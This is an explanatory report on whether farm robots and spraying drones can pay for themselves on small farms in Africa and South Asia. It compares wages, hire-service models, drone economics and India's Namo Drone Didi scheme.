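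The African figures below are monthly legal minimum wages divided by 26 working days. The Indian figures are average wages for men doing farm work, from the Reserve Bank of India's state statistics. Dollar amounts are approximate and use the exchange rates of the time.

| Place and year | Pay in local currency | Dollars a day | Hectares a year the illustrative robot must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
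| Malawi, 2024 | 90,000 kwacha a month | 2.00 | 110 |
| Tanzania, farm work, 2023 | 140,000 shillings a month | 2.30 | 95 |
| Kenya, unskilled farm work, late 2024 | 8,000 shillings a month | 2.40 | 90 |
| Bangladesh, tea pickers, August 2022 | 170 taka a day | 1.80 | 125 |
| India, average, 2022–23 | 346 rupees a day | 4.30 | 50 |
| Madhya Pradesh, India, 2022–23 | 229 rupees a day | 2.85 | 75 |
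| Kerala, India, 2022–23 | 764 rupees a day | 9.50 | 20 |

Of these countries, only Malawi is a low-income economy. Its legal minimum wage may overstate what farm workers earn, because much of the hiring there is informal piecework, which often pays less. Employing Bangladeshi tea pickers costs more than their wage, because their employers also provide housing and rations.

Some of these wages have risen since, although rising prices and weaker currencies offset part of the gain. If Malawi's wage rose by a fifth in dollars, it would reach $2.40, and the area needed would fall to about 90 hectares. Malawi has also been short of foreign currency. An importer who has to buy dollars from unofficial dealers gets fewer per kwacha, which makes local labour cheaper relative to the robot.

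The area a robot needs to pay for itself varies as much within India as it does between countries. The same robot could break even on 20 hectares in Kerala but would need 75 in Madhya Pradesh, so anyone applying an Indian success to Africa needs to know where in India it happened. In the United States, the robot would need less than two hectares, because a field worker there earns around $18 an hour, which is more in a day than a Malawian on the minimum wage earns in two months. This helps explain why companies have designed most farm robots for farms in rich countries. It also means that a company can sell an expensive machine that gets little use in those countries, without making the cheap, durable one that a Malawian hire service would need.

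On these numbers, low wages do not rule robots out. For a $10,000 robot that covers 100 hectares a year, the break-even wage is close to the minimum wages in East Africa. But the example leaves out import duty, transport between farms, idle days and the hire service's profit, all of which raise the break-even wage.

### What else the farmer could use

A robot has to cost less than whatever the farmer would otherwise choose. Hand labour is often not the cheapest alternative, so the farmer may choose a chemical, an ox or a better hand tool.

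Suppose a simple push weeder cuts the hand work in the example from 20 days to 10. A farmer who owns one would then save only 10 days by hiring the robot. As the table shows, the break-even wage at 100 hectares more than doubles to $4.65, even though the robot hasn't changed.

Herbicide is even harder for a robot to compete with. In Zonmon it cost about $40 a hectare and saved 56 days of weeding, so its break-even wage is about 70 cents a day, excluding the small cost of a sprayer. A robot that weeds mechanically for $42 a hectare would be no cheaper than herbicide at any wage, unless it saved more labour or protected the crop better. Families who avoid herbicide because of its risks to health or wildlife may still prefer the robot.

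In rich countries too, a robot can be the better choice on some farms but not on others. In a model of sugar-beet farms in Bavaria, a weeding robot was more profitable than other machines on organic farms, which cannot use synthetic herbicides. On conventional farms, the robot lost money once all costs were counted, while spraying made a profit.

### When nobody is paid

Most smallholders rely on relatives for labor, so they do not compare a machine with a wage bill. A robot would save these families time, but its owner would want payment in cash.

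In the 100-hectare example, suppose a family hires workers for 4 of the 20 days of work per hectare, at $2 a day, and does the other 16 itself. The robot costs $41.83 per hectare and saves $8 in wages. It also frees the family's 16 days, but supervising it takes one, so the family pays the remaining $33.83 for 15 days of its own time, or about $2.25 a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the family would do with the time.

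A day of labor saved during the planting rush is worth more than one saved in a slack month, so a single yearly wage cannot show whether a robot is cheaper than a worker. Farmers could be willing to pay for a robot that works only in the busiest weeks, even if its price looks too high compared with that wage.

A robot can be cheaper than the labour it replaces and still be too expensive for a family. The value of the harvest gives a rough idea of what a family can afford. If maize sells for 25 cents a kilogram, the 7 kg that growers in Golomoti harvest per day of work is worth $1.75. Covering the $42 fee would take 168 kg, more than a tenth of the average harvest from a hectare. Many families eat most of what they grow, so they would have to find the money before the harvest, when they have least.

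If a woman does the weeding and someone else in the household controls the cash, that person would be paying to save her time and may value it less than she does.

### A full costing, for richer farms

Researchers at the University of Münster and the University of California, Davis, published a much more detailed costing, *Techno-economic and environmental assessment of next-generation battery-powered farming robots*, in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. They modelled a 200 kg battery-powered robot growing strawberries, onions, lettuce and peanuts on organic and conventional farms. The robot prepares the soil, sows, controls weeds, irrigates and fertilizes. The researchers did not test a robot in the field, and the modelled machine is a simplified composite based partly on the technical details of existing robots.

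The University of Münster's *Autonomous, battery-powered farming robots could help conserve resources* (2026) adds up the robot's costs and greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of produce, excluding harvesting. With conventional harvesting costs from earlier research included, the robot's total cost ranged from 76% below published production costs to 17% above them, depending on the crop and farming system. Onions and lettuce did particularly well, especially on organic farms, where weeding takes a lot of labour. Emissions were mostly at the low end of published ranges or below them.

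The robot was a fairly small part of the cost. Seeds and seedlings, water, fertilizer, herbicide, electricity and labour made up 72–90% of the total, so most of the possible savings lay there. But the researchers assumed much of this saving. AZoRobotics' *Autonomous Farming Robots Could Cut Costs and Emissions, Study Finds* (2026) explains that they set pesticide, fertilizer and water use at half the conventional level to represent more precise application. The results therefore indicate what precise robots would be worth if they halved these inputs, but are not evidence that they would halve them.

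That assumption matters even more on a farm in a low-income economy. Halving these inputs saves $200 a hectare for a grower who spends $400, but almost nothing for a family that relies on rain, buys little fertilizer and never sprays. For that family, the robot has to pay for itself through savings on labour alone.

The researchers also divided costs by average yields in the European Union and the United States. If a field yields a quarter as much, the robot's cost per kilogram is four times as high. They assumed that supervision takes 15% of the robot's working time, which may be optimistic for small, scattered plots where someone has to carry or drive the machine from one to the next. The published costs they used for comparison come largely from farming systems with expensive labour and heavy use of inputs, so a robot that saves money there might still cost more than a Malawian family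 working with hoes.

The part of the method that estimates the robot's capacity would transfer well. The team calculated how much land the robot could cover in each month of the crop calendar and used the lowest figure as the limit for the year. A hire service in Malawi would need to do the same for the weeks after the first rains before deciding whether 100 hectares is realistic. Peanuts (groundnuts), which many African smallholders grow, would be the obvious crop to start with. The analysis would use local yields, wages and the inputs that families there buy.

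## How can farmers with tiny plots use expensive machines?

Smallholders rarely buy large machines. They pay a hire service to bring one to their field for an hour or two, which spreads the machine's cost over far more land than any one customer has. In Bangladesh, the 2% of farmers who own power tillers (two-wheel tractors) serve the 72% who till by machine, according to a national survey cited in *Agricultural Mechanization and Agricultural Transformation* (Diao, Silver and Takeshima, 2016). Farm robots would probably have to reach small plots the same way.

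### How a hire service covers its costs

The owner is often a farmer with somewhat more land than the neighbours, who uses the machine on the family's fields and then hires it out. *Rentiers and Contractors* describes many such owners in Bangladesh, alongside larger commercial contractors. Customers won't pay more than the job would cost by hand, and owners who charge less than their full cost per hectare, including a share of the machine's price, will eventually stop offering the service. Competition sets the fee between those limits. The fee for ploughing a hectare is about $46 in Ghana and $163 in Rwanda, and fees tend to be lower in countries with more tractors.

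*Mechanization Outsourcing Clusters and Division of Labor in Chinese Agriculture* (Zhang, Yang and Reardon) applies the reasoning behind the break-even formula to combine harvesters. The length of the local harvest limits how many hectares a combine can cut, but its owner can spread the fixed costs over more hectares by following the harvest into other regions.

Extra local customers don't help once the machine is busy every day of the season. Forming a cooperative doesn't help either, because a machine that fifty families own together has the same short season. Customers at the back of the queue also get worse service, because they have to wait longer. Among rice farmers in three northern Ghanaian communities who asked for a tractor, 16% had one within a week of the rain, 47% within two weeks and 82% within three.

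Owners can use a machine for more of the year by travelling with it or using it for other jobs, such as shelling maize. The more expensive the machine, the more it pays to travel. Owners take Chinese rice combines, which cost $11,000 to $25,000, across the country, while a plough costs under $1,000 and is mostly used near home.

### China's travelling crews and Bangladesh's tillers

Peixian, a county in eastern China, had about 2,100 combine harvesters when Zhang and colleagues studied it, and more than 1,000 of them travelled to harvest crops for farmers elsewhere. The business began in 1997, when county officials toured other provinces to look for customers. They trained drivers, printed a pocket calendar of harvest dates, and in 1998 and 1999 escorted a convoy of nearly 50 combines to Henan. The owners did well, others copied them, and by 2000 the combines no longer needed an official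 escort.

Crews now travel in groups of about ten machines and forty people. They pool spare parts and share the cost of a scout, who goes ahead by motorcycle to find work. In a new village they pay a local intermediary 10% of the takings, until they know the farmers well enough to call them directly. Smaller Japanese combines that fit on a truck greatly extended the crews' range from 2003, as did free passage on toll roads from 2004.

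In a 2012 survey of 124 members of Peixian's cooperatives, each combine cut 133 hectares a year for more than 250 farmers. The owner typically earned $14,286, seven times the average rural income per person in the province. Wages, food and lodging made up 56% of the crews' costs, so a self-driving harvester could save a lot of money, though much less where operators earn $2 a day.

China's size partly explains how harvest crews can work for eight months a year. The south grows up to three crops a year and the north-east one, so harvests are spread over many months. A crew in Malawi or Burundi would have to cross borders several times to find eight months of harvest work.

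Bangladesh's tillers were cheap enough to pay for themselves without travelling far. After a flood in 1988 killed many draught animals, the government lifted its import restrictions and let in engines and spare parts duty-free, according to Agrilinks' *Agricultural Mechanization in Bangladesh*. CSISA (2022), a South Asian cereal-farming programme, reports that by 2022 about 700,000 tillers worked more than 97% of the cultivated land, and local workshops met 79% of the demand for machinery spare parts.

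Bangladesh has had more trouble with combine harvesters. Bakhtiar, Mahzab and colleagues (2025), in *Agricultural Mechanization Policy in Bangladesh*, surveyed 400 combine owners. On average, each served 216 farmers on 84 hectares a year and made an operating profit of 489,530 taka, or roughly $4,000. But the government had paid 50–70% of the price of subsidized machines, and its rules require their owners to ask permission before taking them out of the district, which restricts the travel that made Chinese combines profitable. The subsidy records were also poor, and the researchers could not find 28% of the 552 machines they tried to trace.

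### Ghana's subsidized tractor centres

Ghana's government began setting up hire centres in 2007, as private businesses with state-subsidized tractors. According to *Mechanization in Ghana* (Diao, Cossar and colleagues, 2012), 12 pilot centres, and 77 more in 2009 and 2010, each received five to seven tractors at two-thirds of the import price. They paid 20% on delivery and had two to three years to pay the rest, interest-free.

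*Is Specialization in Agricultural Mechanization a Viable Business Model?* (Houssou, Diao and colleagues, 2012) calculated how much land a tractor had to plough to earn more than the same money in a savings account. In the south, a subsidized tractor needed 186 hectares a year and could plough at most 243, working 60 days at about four hectares a day. In the north, it needed 287 hectares, but the 45-day season allowed only 182. Even a perfectly run centre there would have lost money on ploughing, and few providers offered any other service.

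Actual providers, including some outside the scheme, averaged 83 hectares in the south and 68 in the north. Only six in the sample made a profit on their investment. Tractors broke down often, and parts and mechanics were scarce. The government bought whichever brands foreign lenders would finance and kept changing them, so dealers couldn't build a steady trade in parts. Drivers were paid by the acre and covered none of the fuel or repair costs, so they had little reason to look after the machine. The centres charged farmers the same fees as other providers did, so the subsidy didn't reach farmers.

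Ghanaians who bought their own tractors seem to have done better. In a 2013 survey in the north, ploughing for others was profitable for 54% of owners, and for 85% once researchers counted the benefit of ploughing their own land on time. The average area owners reported ploughing for other farmers was 167 hectares or more, which is close to or above the most that Houssou and colleagues thought possible in a northern season, so the areas may be too high. At the Kpong irrigation scheme, people who bought power tillers privately made $542 a year, while those who got them from the government or charities lost $311. People who risk their own savings may also be better managers, so public supply may not explain the whole gap.

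These areas are a more realistic guide to what a robot hire service could cover. The last column applies them to the example $10,000 robot from the cost calculations, which had to cover 100 hectares a year to break even at a wage of $2.20.

| Hire service | Hectares a year | Robot's break-even wage if it covered the same area |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling combine, Peixian, China | 133 | $1.70 |
| Combine, Bangladesh | 84 | $2.60 |
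| Tractor provider, southern Ghana | 83 | $2.65 |
| Tractor provider, northern Ghana | 68 | $3.20 |

At northern Ghana's level of use, the robot would cost more than hand labour at any of the East African minimum wages. A weeding robot may also cover less ground than a tractor, which covers four hectares a day.

### Which fields a robot can work

Small plots are mainly a problem for machines that are wide or slow to move, such as tractors, combines and ground robots for weeding or planting. If packing up, moving and restarting took ten minutes each time, the illustrative robot would spend over four hours a day switching between its 25 Zonmon-sized fields. Combines also need a clear way in, so farmers in Ethiopia's Arsi region formed groups with adjoining land. In two districts there, 78% and 59% of farmers used combines in 1995, at 20–30% less than the cost of hired hand labour.

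Hills make ploughing and combine harvesting difficult, and a weeding robot may tip over on them. In China, where maize is grown on hills more often than wheat, 62% of maize growers ploughed by machine in 2012, compared with 90% of wheat growers. A drone can spray a slope if it can follow the ground closely.

Many African families grow maize, beans and root crops in the same field. Ordinary combines are unsuitable there because they cannot harvest one crop and leave the others standing. Many selective herbicides are unsuitable too, because a chemical that spares maize may kill beans. A weeding robot would have to recognize every crop in the mixture. According to Diao and colleagues' comparison of Asia and Africa, hire services also find it harder to serve a whole village in one visit, because neighbours with different crops want the machine at different times.

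Weeders that run between rows and harvesters that take in one row at a time need evenly spaced rows. American maize harvesters suited Chinese smallholders badly for this reason, and only 28% of maize growers harvested by machine in 2012, compared with 86% of wheat growers. A camera may let a weeder follow a crooked row, but the gaps between rows must still be wide enough for its wheels.

Mud in flooded rice fields stops most wheeled robots from weeding, transplanting and harvesting. Tracks, floats and special wheels help, and drones can fly over it.

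The stationary tasks, such as threshing and pumping, escape nearly all of these conditions.

### Keeping the robot running

A lack of mains power hinders battery-powered ploughing much more than weeding, because ploughing takes far more energy. Ploughing 20 centimetres deep, in soil with a fairly typical resistance of 50 kilopascals, takes 50,000 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100 million joules a hectare, or 28 kilowatt-hours, before any losses. A one-kilowatt set of solar panels produces about five kilowatt-hours on a sunny day, so it would need nearly six such days to supply the energy for one hectare. By the same calculation, scraping out weeds three centimetres deep takes about four kilowatt-hours a hectare, which the panels could supply in less than a day. Spraying drones need fast charging all day, so without mains power their crews would have to carry a generator or a large stock of batteries.

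Phone signal matters most for machines that receive position corrections over the mobile network, including many drones, and for seeders or transplanters that must plant in straight rows. A weeding robot that recognizes plants with its own cameras and computer can work offline, although its owner still needs a phone to find customers. Only 28% of rural people in developing countries had internet access in 2020, compared with 65% in towns, according to FAO. allAfrica's *AI Offers Promise for Agriculture, but Smallholder Farmers Risk Being Left Behind* (2026) names poor connections, devices and digital skills as the biggest barrier to AI on farms in developing countries. When farmers hire the machine as a service, though, only the operator needs the device and the skills.

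Breakdowns do the most damage in tasks with a short season, such as planting, weeding and harvesting. Bangladeshi combines lost an average of 12 days a year, or 17% of their working days, often because parts or mechanics were unavailable. Only 21% of owners had been trained to operate the machine. Losing 12 days of a four-week weeding season would cut the area the illustrative robot could weed from 100 hectares to 57. Village workshops can copy a tiller blade but not a camera or a motor controller. Many African countries that let in tractors duty-free still tax spare parts.

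Scarce credit makes combines and robots harder to buy than cheaper equipment such as knapsack sprayers or small threshers. In northern Ghana, 84% of medium-scale farmers with tractors had paid for them entirely from savings. African banks often can't accept land under customary tenure as security for a loan. Among Bangladeshi combine owners who borrowed, 6% used a bank and nearly half used moneylenders or acquaintances, at an average interest rate of 22%.

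Import rules can affect any task. Bakhtiar and colleagues estimate that removing Bangladesh's tariffs would lower the price of a combine by at least 25%, without anyone having to choose who receives a subsidy. Flight rules affect only aerial work, such as spraying and spreading fertilizer or seed. Requiring a separate permit for each flight could make drone hire impossible even where the drone is cheap, because pests can spread before the permit is issued.

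### Machines designed for other people's crops

A robot may also be wrong for the crop. Moscona and Sastry, in *Inappropriate Technology*, tested whether inventors adapt farm technology to the rich countries where they work, making it less useful elsewhere. They combined data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output with data on where each crop pest and disease occurs. They found that inventors focused on conditions in the leading countries. Where a crop faced different pests, less of the new technology reached farmers and they produced less. In their model, this mismatch accounts for 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

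The evidence on pests concerns biology rather than robots, but robot makers have the same incentive to design for the richest customers. The problem is probably worse for cassava, millet and teff, which are minor crops or almost absent in rich countries. A cassava harvester has to dig up brittle roots of unpredictable shape, often from mounds. Sahelian farmers often grow millet mixed with cowpeas. Ethiopian farmers usually scatter teff seed by hand, so there are no rows to follow, and a camera could easily confuse the crop, a fine grass, with grassy weeds.

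AI makes it cheaper to adapt part of a machine to local crops. A research institute could photograph and label teff seedlings, then retrain a weeding model without redesigning the machine. The machine would still need a tool that could remove a weed from a dense stand of teff without pulling up the crop. Adapting hardware locally has a poor record in Africa. The Kabanyolo tractor in Uganda and the Tinkabi in Swaziland could not compete with imports, and their makers gave up. Chinese and Indian manufacturers are more likely than American ones to get the size and price right because they already build for small rice and wheat farms, but machines designed for those crops can't harvest cassava.

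### Who has adopted automation so far

*Agricultural digitalization and automation in low- and middle-income countries* (McCampbell, 2022) examines ten of the cases behind FAO's 2022 report on automation. Most of the products were software, often on a smartphone, that advised farmers and left the physical work to them. FAO lists price and digital skills as barriers, and McCampbell also found weak support from policy and institutions. She expects large and wealthy farms to benefit first from advanced machines.

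She also excluded full robotics from the start, judging it too advanced and expensive for most smallholders, which partly explains why none of her ten cases involves robots. She interviewed technology providers and farmers' organizations, so her interviews can't show what share of farmers use these technologies.

FAO's report describes smallholders hiring machines through services that take bookings by phone. TROTRO Tractor has registered 75,000 farmers in six African countries, though not all of them may use it regularly. It takes a commission on each job and accepts bookings from basic phones as well as smartphones. Tun Yat, in Myanmar, has more than 20,000 customers, most of them with under two hectares. Many of these services track their machines by satellite, so an owner can check where a driver has been and how much land he has worked, which addresses one of the weaknesses of Ghana's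 centres. On these farms, automation has reached the booking and supervision of machines before the field work.

### Would small robots suit small plots better?

Some researchers expect small electric robots to succeed where tractors failed. A driver costs about the same on a small tractor as on a large one, which favours large machines. Robots need no driver, so several small ones could do the work of one big machine. They could also turn in tight corners and pass between trees and stumps. A hire service could start with one robot and buy another with its earnings. Once it had several, a single breakdown wouldn't stop the business.

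Replacing drivers saves the least money where wages are lowest, so this argument is strongest in rich countries. A low price and small size are also advantages in poorer countries, and Bangladesh's tillers show how much they can matter. But small machines have not spread on their own in much of Africa. Diao, Silver and Takeshima report about 6,000 two-wheel tractors in Tanzania and 4,100 in Ethiopia, mostly after government promotion, and probably only a few hundred each in Kenya and Zimbabwe. African farmers reportedly prefer large tractors, which may cope better with their soils.

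The case for small robots is stronger for weeding and spraying than for ploughing, because hard soil is much less of an obstacle to a light robot in those two tasks. The evidence for ground robots still comes mostly from designs and models. Hired drones are further along. TROTRO already connects African farmers with drone owners who spray herbicide, and groups of women in India hire out spraying drones in their villages.

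## Which automated machines already work on small farms?

Spraying drones are the only farm robots that smallholders use in large numbers so far. Most farmers who use them hire them by the field, especially in China and South-East Asia. The other automated machines on or near small farms mostly stay in one place, such as switches that start an irrigation pump by phone, optical sorters that remove bad grains, and automatic feeders for fish ponds.

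### How a drone sprays a field

A spraying drone carries a tank, a pump and nozzles under its propellers. According to *Droplet Deposition Distribution Prediction Method for a Six-Rotor Plant Protection UAV*, a pilot can fly it by remote control or let it steer itself by satellite positioning. For an automatic flight, the pilot marks the field's boundary and any trees or poles on the controller. Software then plans parallel passes across the field, spaced so that the strips of spray meet, and the drone flies them. If the tank or battery runs low, the drone returns to the pilot and later resumes where it stopped.

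A radar or similar sensor on the drone measures the distance to the crop, and the flight controller adjusts the rotors to keep that distance constant as the ground rises and falls. Wind carries the droplets away if the drone flies too high, and the spray lands in narrow stripes if it flies too low. *UAV-based application of fungicides for management of blast disease in rice* reports that in earlier tests against planthoppers, an insect pest of rice, a height of 1.5 metres and a speed of 5 metres a second put the most spray on the lower part of the plants.

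To apply an even dose, the pump has to match the drone's speed:

flow = dose per hectare × width of the strip × speed

If a drone sprays 25 litres a hectare in strips 4 metres wide and flies at 5 metres a second, it covers 1,200 square metres a minute, so the pump has to deliver 3 litres a minute. At that speed, a hectare takes a little over eight minutes, plus turns and refills. If the drone slows to 4 metres a second, the pump has to slow to 2.4 litres a minute.

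These drones need little AI, because they treat the whole field the same way and a person still decides what to spray and when. In *The global drone revolution in agriculture*, an interview from the International Food Policy Research Institute, researcher Ben Belton says most drones can't yet adjust the dose to what they detect below them.

Spraying also requires less precision than weeding. The drone never touches the plants, and if it flies ten centimetres off course, it still wets nearly the same leaves, whereas a weeding blade that far off would cut down the crop row. Mud and stumps don't affect the drone, and slopes matter little. Spraying is so quick that one drone can serve many farms in a day. The same drones can also spread fertilizer and sow rice.

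### Where the drones are

The Chinese manufacturer DJI dominates the farm drone market. DJI Agriculture (2025) estimated that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use at the end of 2024, and DJI Agriculture (2026) estimated more than 600,000 a year later. Both figures come from the company itself, and the 2026 announcement doesn't explain how DJI determined how many of the drones it sold were still in use.

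Belton and his colleagues made separate estimates in 2025 by searching online in several languages. They found about 250,000 farm drones in China, 20,000 in Japan, 15,000 in Thailand, 12,000 in Brazil, 8,000 in South Korea, 6,000 in Turkey, 5,500 in the United States and 4,000 in Vietnam, or about 320,000 in total from all manufacturers. A report by DJI and the newspaper *Farmers' Daily* gave a world total of over 500,000 for June 2025, according to FreshPlaza's *China reports global growth in agricultural drone use*. Some of the difference could come from countries missing from Belton's list, such as India and Argentina, and from drones that their owners have retired.

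Drones worked on 30% of Thailand's farmland in 2023, up from almost none in 2019, according to Human Progress' *Agricultural drones are saving farmers time and money globally*. Two-wheel tractors, by contrast, took about two decades to become common in the country's north-east. Falling prices helped drones spread quickly. The cost of a drone per kilogram it could carry fell to about a fifth of its 2017 level by 2023, and a widely used model now costs around $5,000 in China.

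By the industry's count, Chinese drones treated 173 million hectares in 2024 for about $1.8 billion, or roughly $10 a hectare. Each drone treated roughly 700 hectares that year. The total is more land than China farms because a drone may treat the same field several times. The 30% figures for other countries may also include repeat treatments, so the share of farmers who use drones could be lower.

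None of the eight countries on Belton's list is a low-income economy, and there seems to be no published count for the group. Nowhere in Africa do drones cover anything like 30% of farmland, African Business' *Drones for development take to Africa’s skies* (2026) reports. The low-income cases on record are small:

- In Rwanda, a start-up called Ampere Vision sprays the 130 hectares of the Koubite cooperative and has a $10,000 grant to expand. Its founder says that a drone covers 21 hectares in a day and that hand spraying takes three or four days.
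- In Malawi and Mozambique, the company Unitrans Africa was already using large DJI drones in 2021, when it bought a fleet of seven to serve several countries, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Cutting-edge crop-spraying drones for Africa* (2021).
- In Madagascar, a health project sprayed rice fields with a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae. Field workers told the researchers behind *Perceptions and acceptability of drone-based larviciding using Bacillus thuringiensis israelensis* that they liked the speed and that the drone didn't trample the rice. One said that nobody could have treated so large a valley by hand.

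The Malagasy drones did a job that people had not been doing, so they saved no labour. The Rwandan drone operator gets 130 hectares of work from one customer, the cooperative, and few smallholders could offer that much.

Flight rules differ widely within Africa. The founder of a South African drone company told African Business that certification took two and a half years, and that adding each new drone takes another 8 to 12 weeks. Drone companies in Ghana describe their regulator as helpful. Drones have carried blood to clinics in Rwanda since 2016, so officials there at least have long experience of approving flights.

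### India's drone sisters

India has tried to bring drones to small farms through women's self-help groups, which are village savings and credit groups. The Namo Drone Didi scheme set out to help 15,000 groups each buy a drone to hire out, at a cost of 12.6 billion rupees, or about $150 million. The government pays 80% of the price, up to 800,000 rupees, and the group can borrow the rest at a subsidized rate. One woman from each group trains as a pilot for 15 days. The government expected each group to spray 2,000–2,500 acres a year and earn at least 100,000 rupees, according to *Namo Drone Didi* (2024), a briefing from PIB, the government's press office.

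Few of the drones have arrived. Fertilizer companies gave out 1,094 in 2023–24, and 500 of these counted towards the scheme. In March 2025 the government promised the other 14,500 by the end of the 2025–26 financial year (Rajya Sabha, 2025). In July a minister said that officials had told each state how many to expect (Tripurainfo, *IMPLEMENTATION OF DRONE DIDI SCHEME*, 2025). In late March 2026, days before the deadline, the official total was still 500, or 3% of the target (Indian Chemical News, *500 drones distributed under Namo Drone Didi Scheme*, 2026). The companies had bought those 500 with their own money, so the 80% subsidy does not appear to have paid for any drones by then.

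The best evidence on how the delivered drones perform comes from a government research institute's survey of 22 of the pilots and 120 farmers in Uttar Pradesh, conducted mostly by phone (Jain, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Harvesting Benefits of Drone Technology in Agriculture*). The pilots sprayed an average of 158 acres (64 hectares) each over the July–September season, but individual totals ranged from 3 to 500 acres. Those who sprayed more than the average lived about 3 km from the fertilizer company's support centre, compared with about 11 km for the others, and more of them had a relative working as their assistant.

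Batteries limit the area too. The surveyed pilots could spray two or three acres on a pair of batteries, which then took about two hours to charge. The scheme's package contains five sets, enough for 10–15 acres before the pilot has to wait. If she didn't recharge in the field, 2,000 acres would take her at least 133 days of good weather.

Sangeeta Malviya, a drone pilot in Madhya Pradesh, had a harder time. By her account in Feminism in India's *In Madhya Pradesh, ‘NaMo Drone Didi’ And Their Drone Meet The Limits*, her battery gave eight or nine minutes of flight, about enough for an acre, then had to cool for half an hour and charge for nearly two hours. With one set of batteries, that cycle allows three or four acres in a working day, which fits the 80 acres she sprayed in a month. When the drone's satellite positioning failed, technicians took 10 to 15 days to come. The battery later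 failed after its warranty had run out. A new one costs 40,000–50,000 rupees, more than she could afford, and her drone has been idle since December 2025, although farmers still ask for it.

Even a battery that works is expensive. Jain and colleagues report that a pair of batteries lasts about 500 acres. If Malviya's replacement lasted as long, it would cost her 80–100 rupees an acre, nearly half what she charges.

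### What the pilots earn

Published claims about the pilots' earnings are hard to reconcile. The table divides the earnings in each claim by the area sprayed. The Haryana, Varanasi and Chhattisgarh figures come from NITI Aayog's *From Fields to Flight Paths* (2025), a collection of success stories from the government's policy think tank.

| Who | Acres sprayed | Reported income, rupees | Rupees per acre |
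|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, Uttar Pradesh, one season | 158 | 47,647 | 300 |
| One pilot, Haryana, five weeks | 150, twice | nearly 50,000 | 165 |
| Nine women, Varanasi, ten months | 2,500 | 338,000 in all | 135 |
| Sangeeta Malviya, Madhya Pradesh, one month | 80 | 16,000–17,000 | 200–210 |
| Fifteen women, Chhattisgarh, one year | 500 | 100,000 each | 3,000 |

The Chhattisgarh women can't have earned 100,000 rupees each from spraying 500 acres between them. Pilots charge 200–250 rupees an acre in Punjab and Haryana and 300 in the Uttar Pradesh survey, so 500 acres would bring in at most 150,000 rupees in total. The 100,000-rupee figure may include the women's other work. It also conflicts with NITI Aayog's own total of just over 600,000 rupees for more than 50 women in all the places it describes.

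The Uttar Pradesh figures are more believable, but they seem to be revenue before costs, because the lowest and highest incomes, 900 and 150,000 rupees, are exactly 300 times the smallest and largest areas. That money has to cover batteries, transport and repairs.

It also doesn't cover the cost of the drone. Jain and colleagues put the full cost of a drone and its accessories at 1.4 million rupees, about $16,500, or more than three times the Chinese price. Spread over five years at 15% interest, that comes to nearly 420,000 rupees a year. A group that reached the official target of 2,000 acres a year would have to set aside about 210 rupees an acre, which is most or all of the fee in Punjab and Haryana. A group that had two average Uttar Pradesh seasons a year would need over 1,300 rupees an acre. The average drone in China covers less than the Indian target, even though the trade is much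 better established there. India's figures are therefore weak evidence on whether unsubsidized drone hire could work in a poorer country, which would be much better tested with a $5,000 drone and a busy operator.

### What work does a drone save?

Spraying an acre takes 11 minutes by drone and 120 minutes by hand, according to the farmers and pilots in Uttar Pradesh. The drone's time is counted from take-off, so it excludes travel, mixing chemicals, mapping the field and charging. By these figures, a drone would save about four and a half hours a hectare, or just over half a working day. A farmer who sprays three times in a season would save less than two working days per hectare.

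Because the drone saves so little labor, the break-even wage is high even for a cheap machine in heavy use. A $5,000 drone that lasts five years costs $1,490 a year at 15% interest. If it treats 700 hectares a year, as in China, it costs $2.13 a hectare. It saves 0.56 days of labor per hectare, so the break-even wage is $3.80 a day, before batteries, repairs or transport. That is well above the minimum wages in Malawi and Kenya.

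Hand spraying may cost more than ordinary wages suggest, though. Uttar Pradesh farmers put the labour cost at 437 rupees an acre, compared with the drone's fee of 300. At India's average farm wage, two hours of work would cost less than 90. Jain and colleagues don't explain the gap, but workers may charge extra for unpleasant and dangerous work, or expect half a day's pay for any job. If workers who spray by hand in Malawi charge a similar premium, hiring a drone could save farmers money there too. Belton says that hiring a drone generally costs about the same as, or less than, hiring people or other machines, but he expects much less demand where labour is plentiful.

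The large saving in labour, like Zonmon's 56 days of weeding a hectare, comes from the herbicide, and a knapsack sprayer delivers it almost as well as a drone. With a drone, farmers also get a pilot who brings the equipment and has some training, and they have much less water to carry. Farmers in Uttar Pradesh used 200 litres an acre by hand and 10 by drone. Over a hectare, the drone needs a couple of buckets of water instead of half a tonne, which could matter a good deal to a family who fetch it on foot. Jain and colleagues' pilots worked mostly in rice and sugarcane, which are awkward to walk through with a sprayer.

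The evidence that drones raise yields is weaker. In Uttar Pradesh, farmers who hired drones had 4.1% higher rice yields and 1.6% higher sugarcane yields, but neither difference was statistically significant. Farmers also chose whether to hire a drone, so some of the difference may be because better farmers were more likely to hire one. Jain and colleagues mention that some articles claim gains of up to 35%.

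Spraying by drone doesn't always control pests better than spraying by hand. *Preparation and Comprehensive Evaluation of the Efficacy and Safety of Chlorantraniliprole Nanosuspension* reports a Chinese rice trial in which a standard insecticide controlled about 85% of leaf-folder caterpillars when workers sprayed it by hand but less than 80% when a drone did. A new formulation with much finer particles controlled over 90% when sprayed by drone. Farmers in low-income economies who hire a drone will probably use whatever insecticide the local shop sells, which manufacturers formulated for knapsack sprayers.

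The strongest argument for drones is that they are safer for the person spraying. Someone with a knapsack sprayer walks through the spray, while a drone pilot stands well away from it. The review *Characteristics of unmanned aerial spraying systems and related spray drift* cites a preliminary study in rice that found the drone operator's exposure was almost zero. However, the pilot or an assistant still has to fill the tank, and the liquid they handle is twenty times more concentrated if the same dose is mixed into a twentieth of the water.

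Drone spraying may leave people nearby worse off. The review also cites tests in which droplets from drones drifted further than those from a backpack sprayer. A Thai shrimp farmer told Belton that she had given up shrimp because pesticide from drones over the neighbouring rice blew into her pond and the animals stopped eating. On plots of a seventh of a hectare, a neighbour's food crop, well or children may be only a few metres from the flight path.

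### Pumps and sorters

Remote-controlled pumps need far less technology than drones. A box with a SIM card beside the pump connects to its switch. When the farmer calls or texts, the box turns on the switch and texts back whether the motor has started. In much of India, power for irrigation arrives for only a few hours, often at night, so the device spares the farmer a walk in the dark to check whether the pump will run. A cheaper switch starts the pump whenever the power comes on, which also saves the walk but can waste a lot of water unless a soil-moisture sensor controls it.

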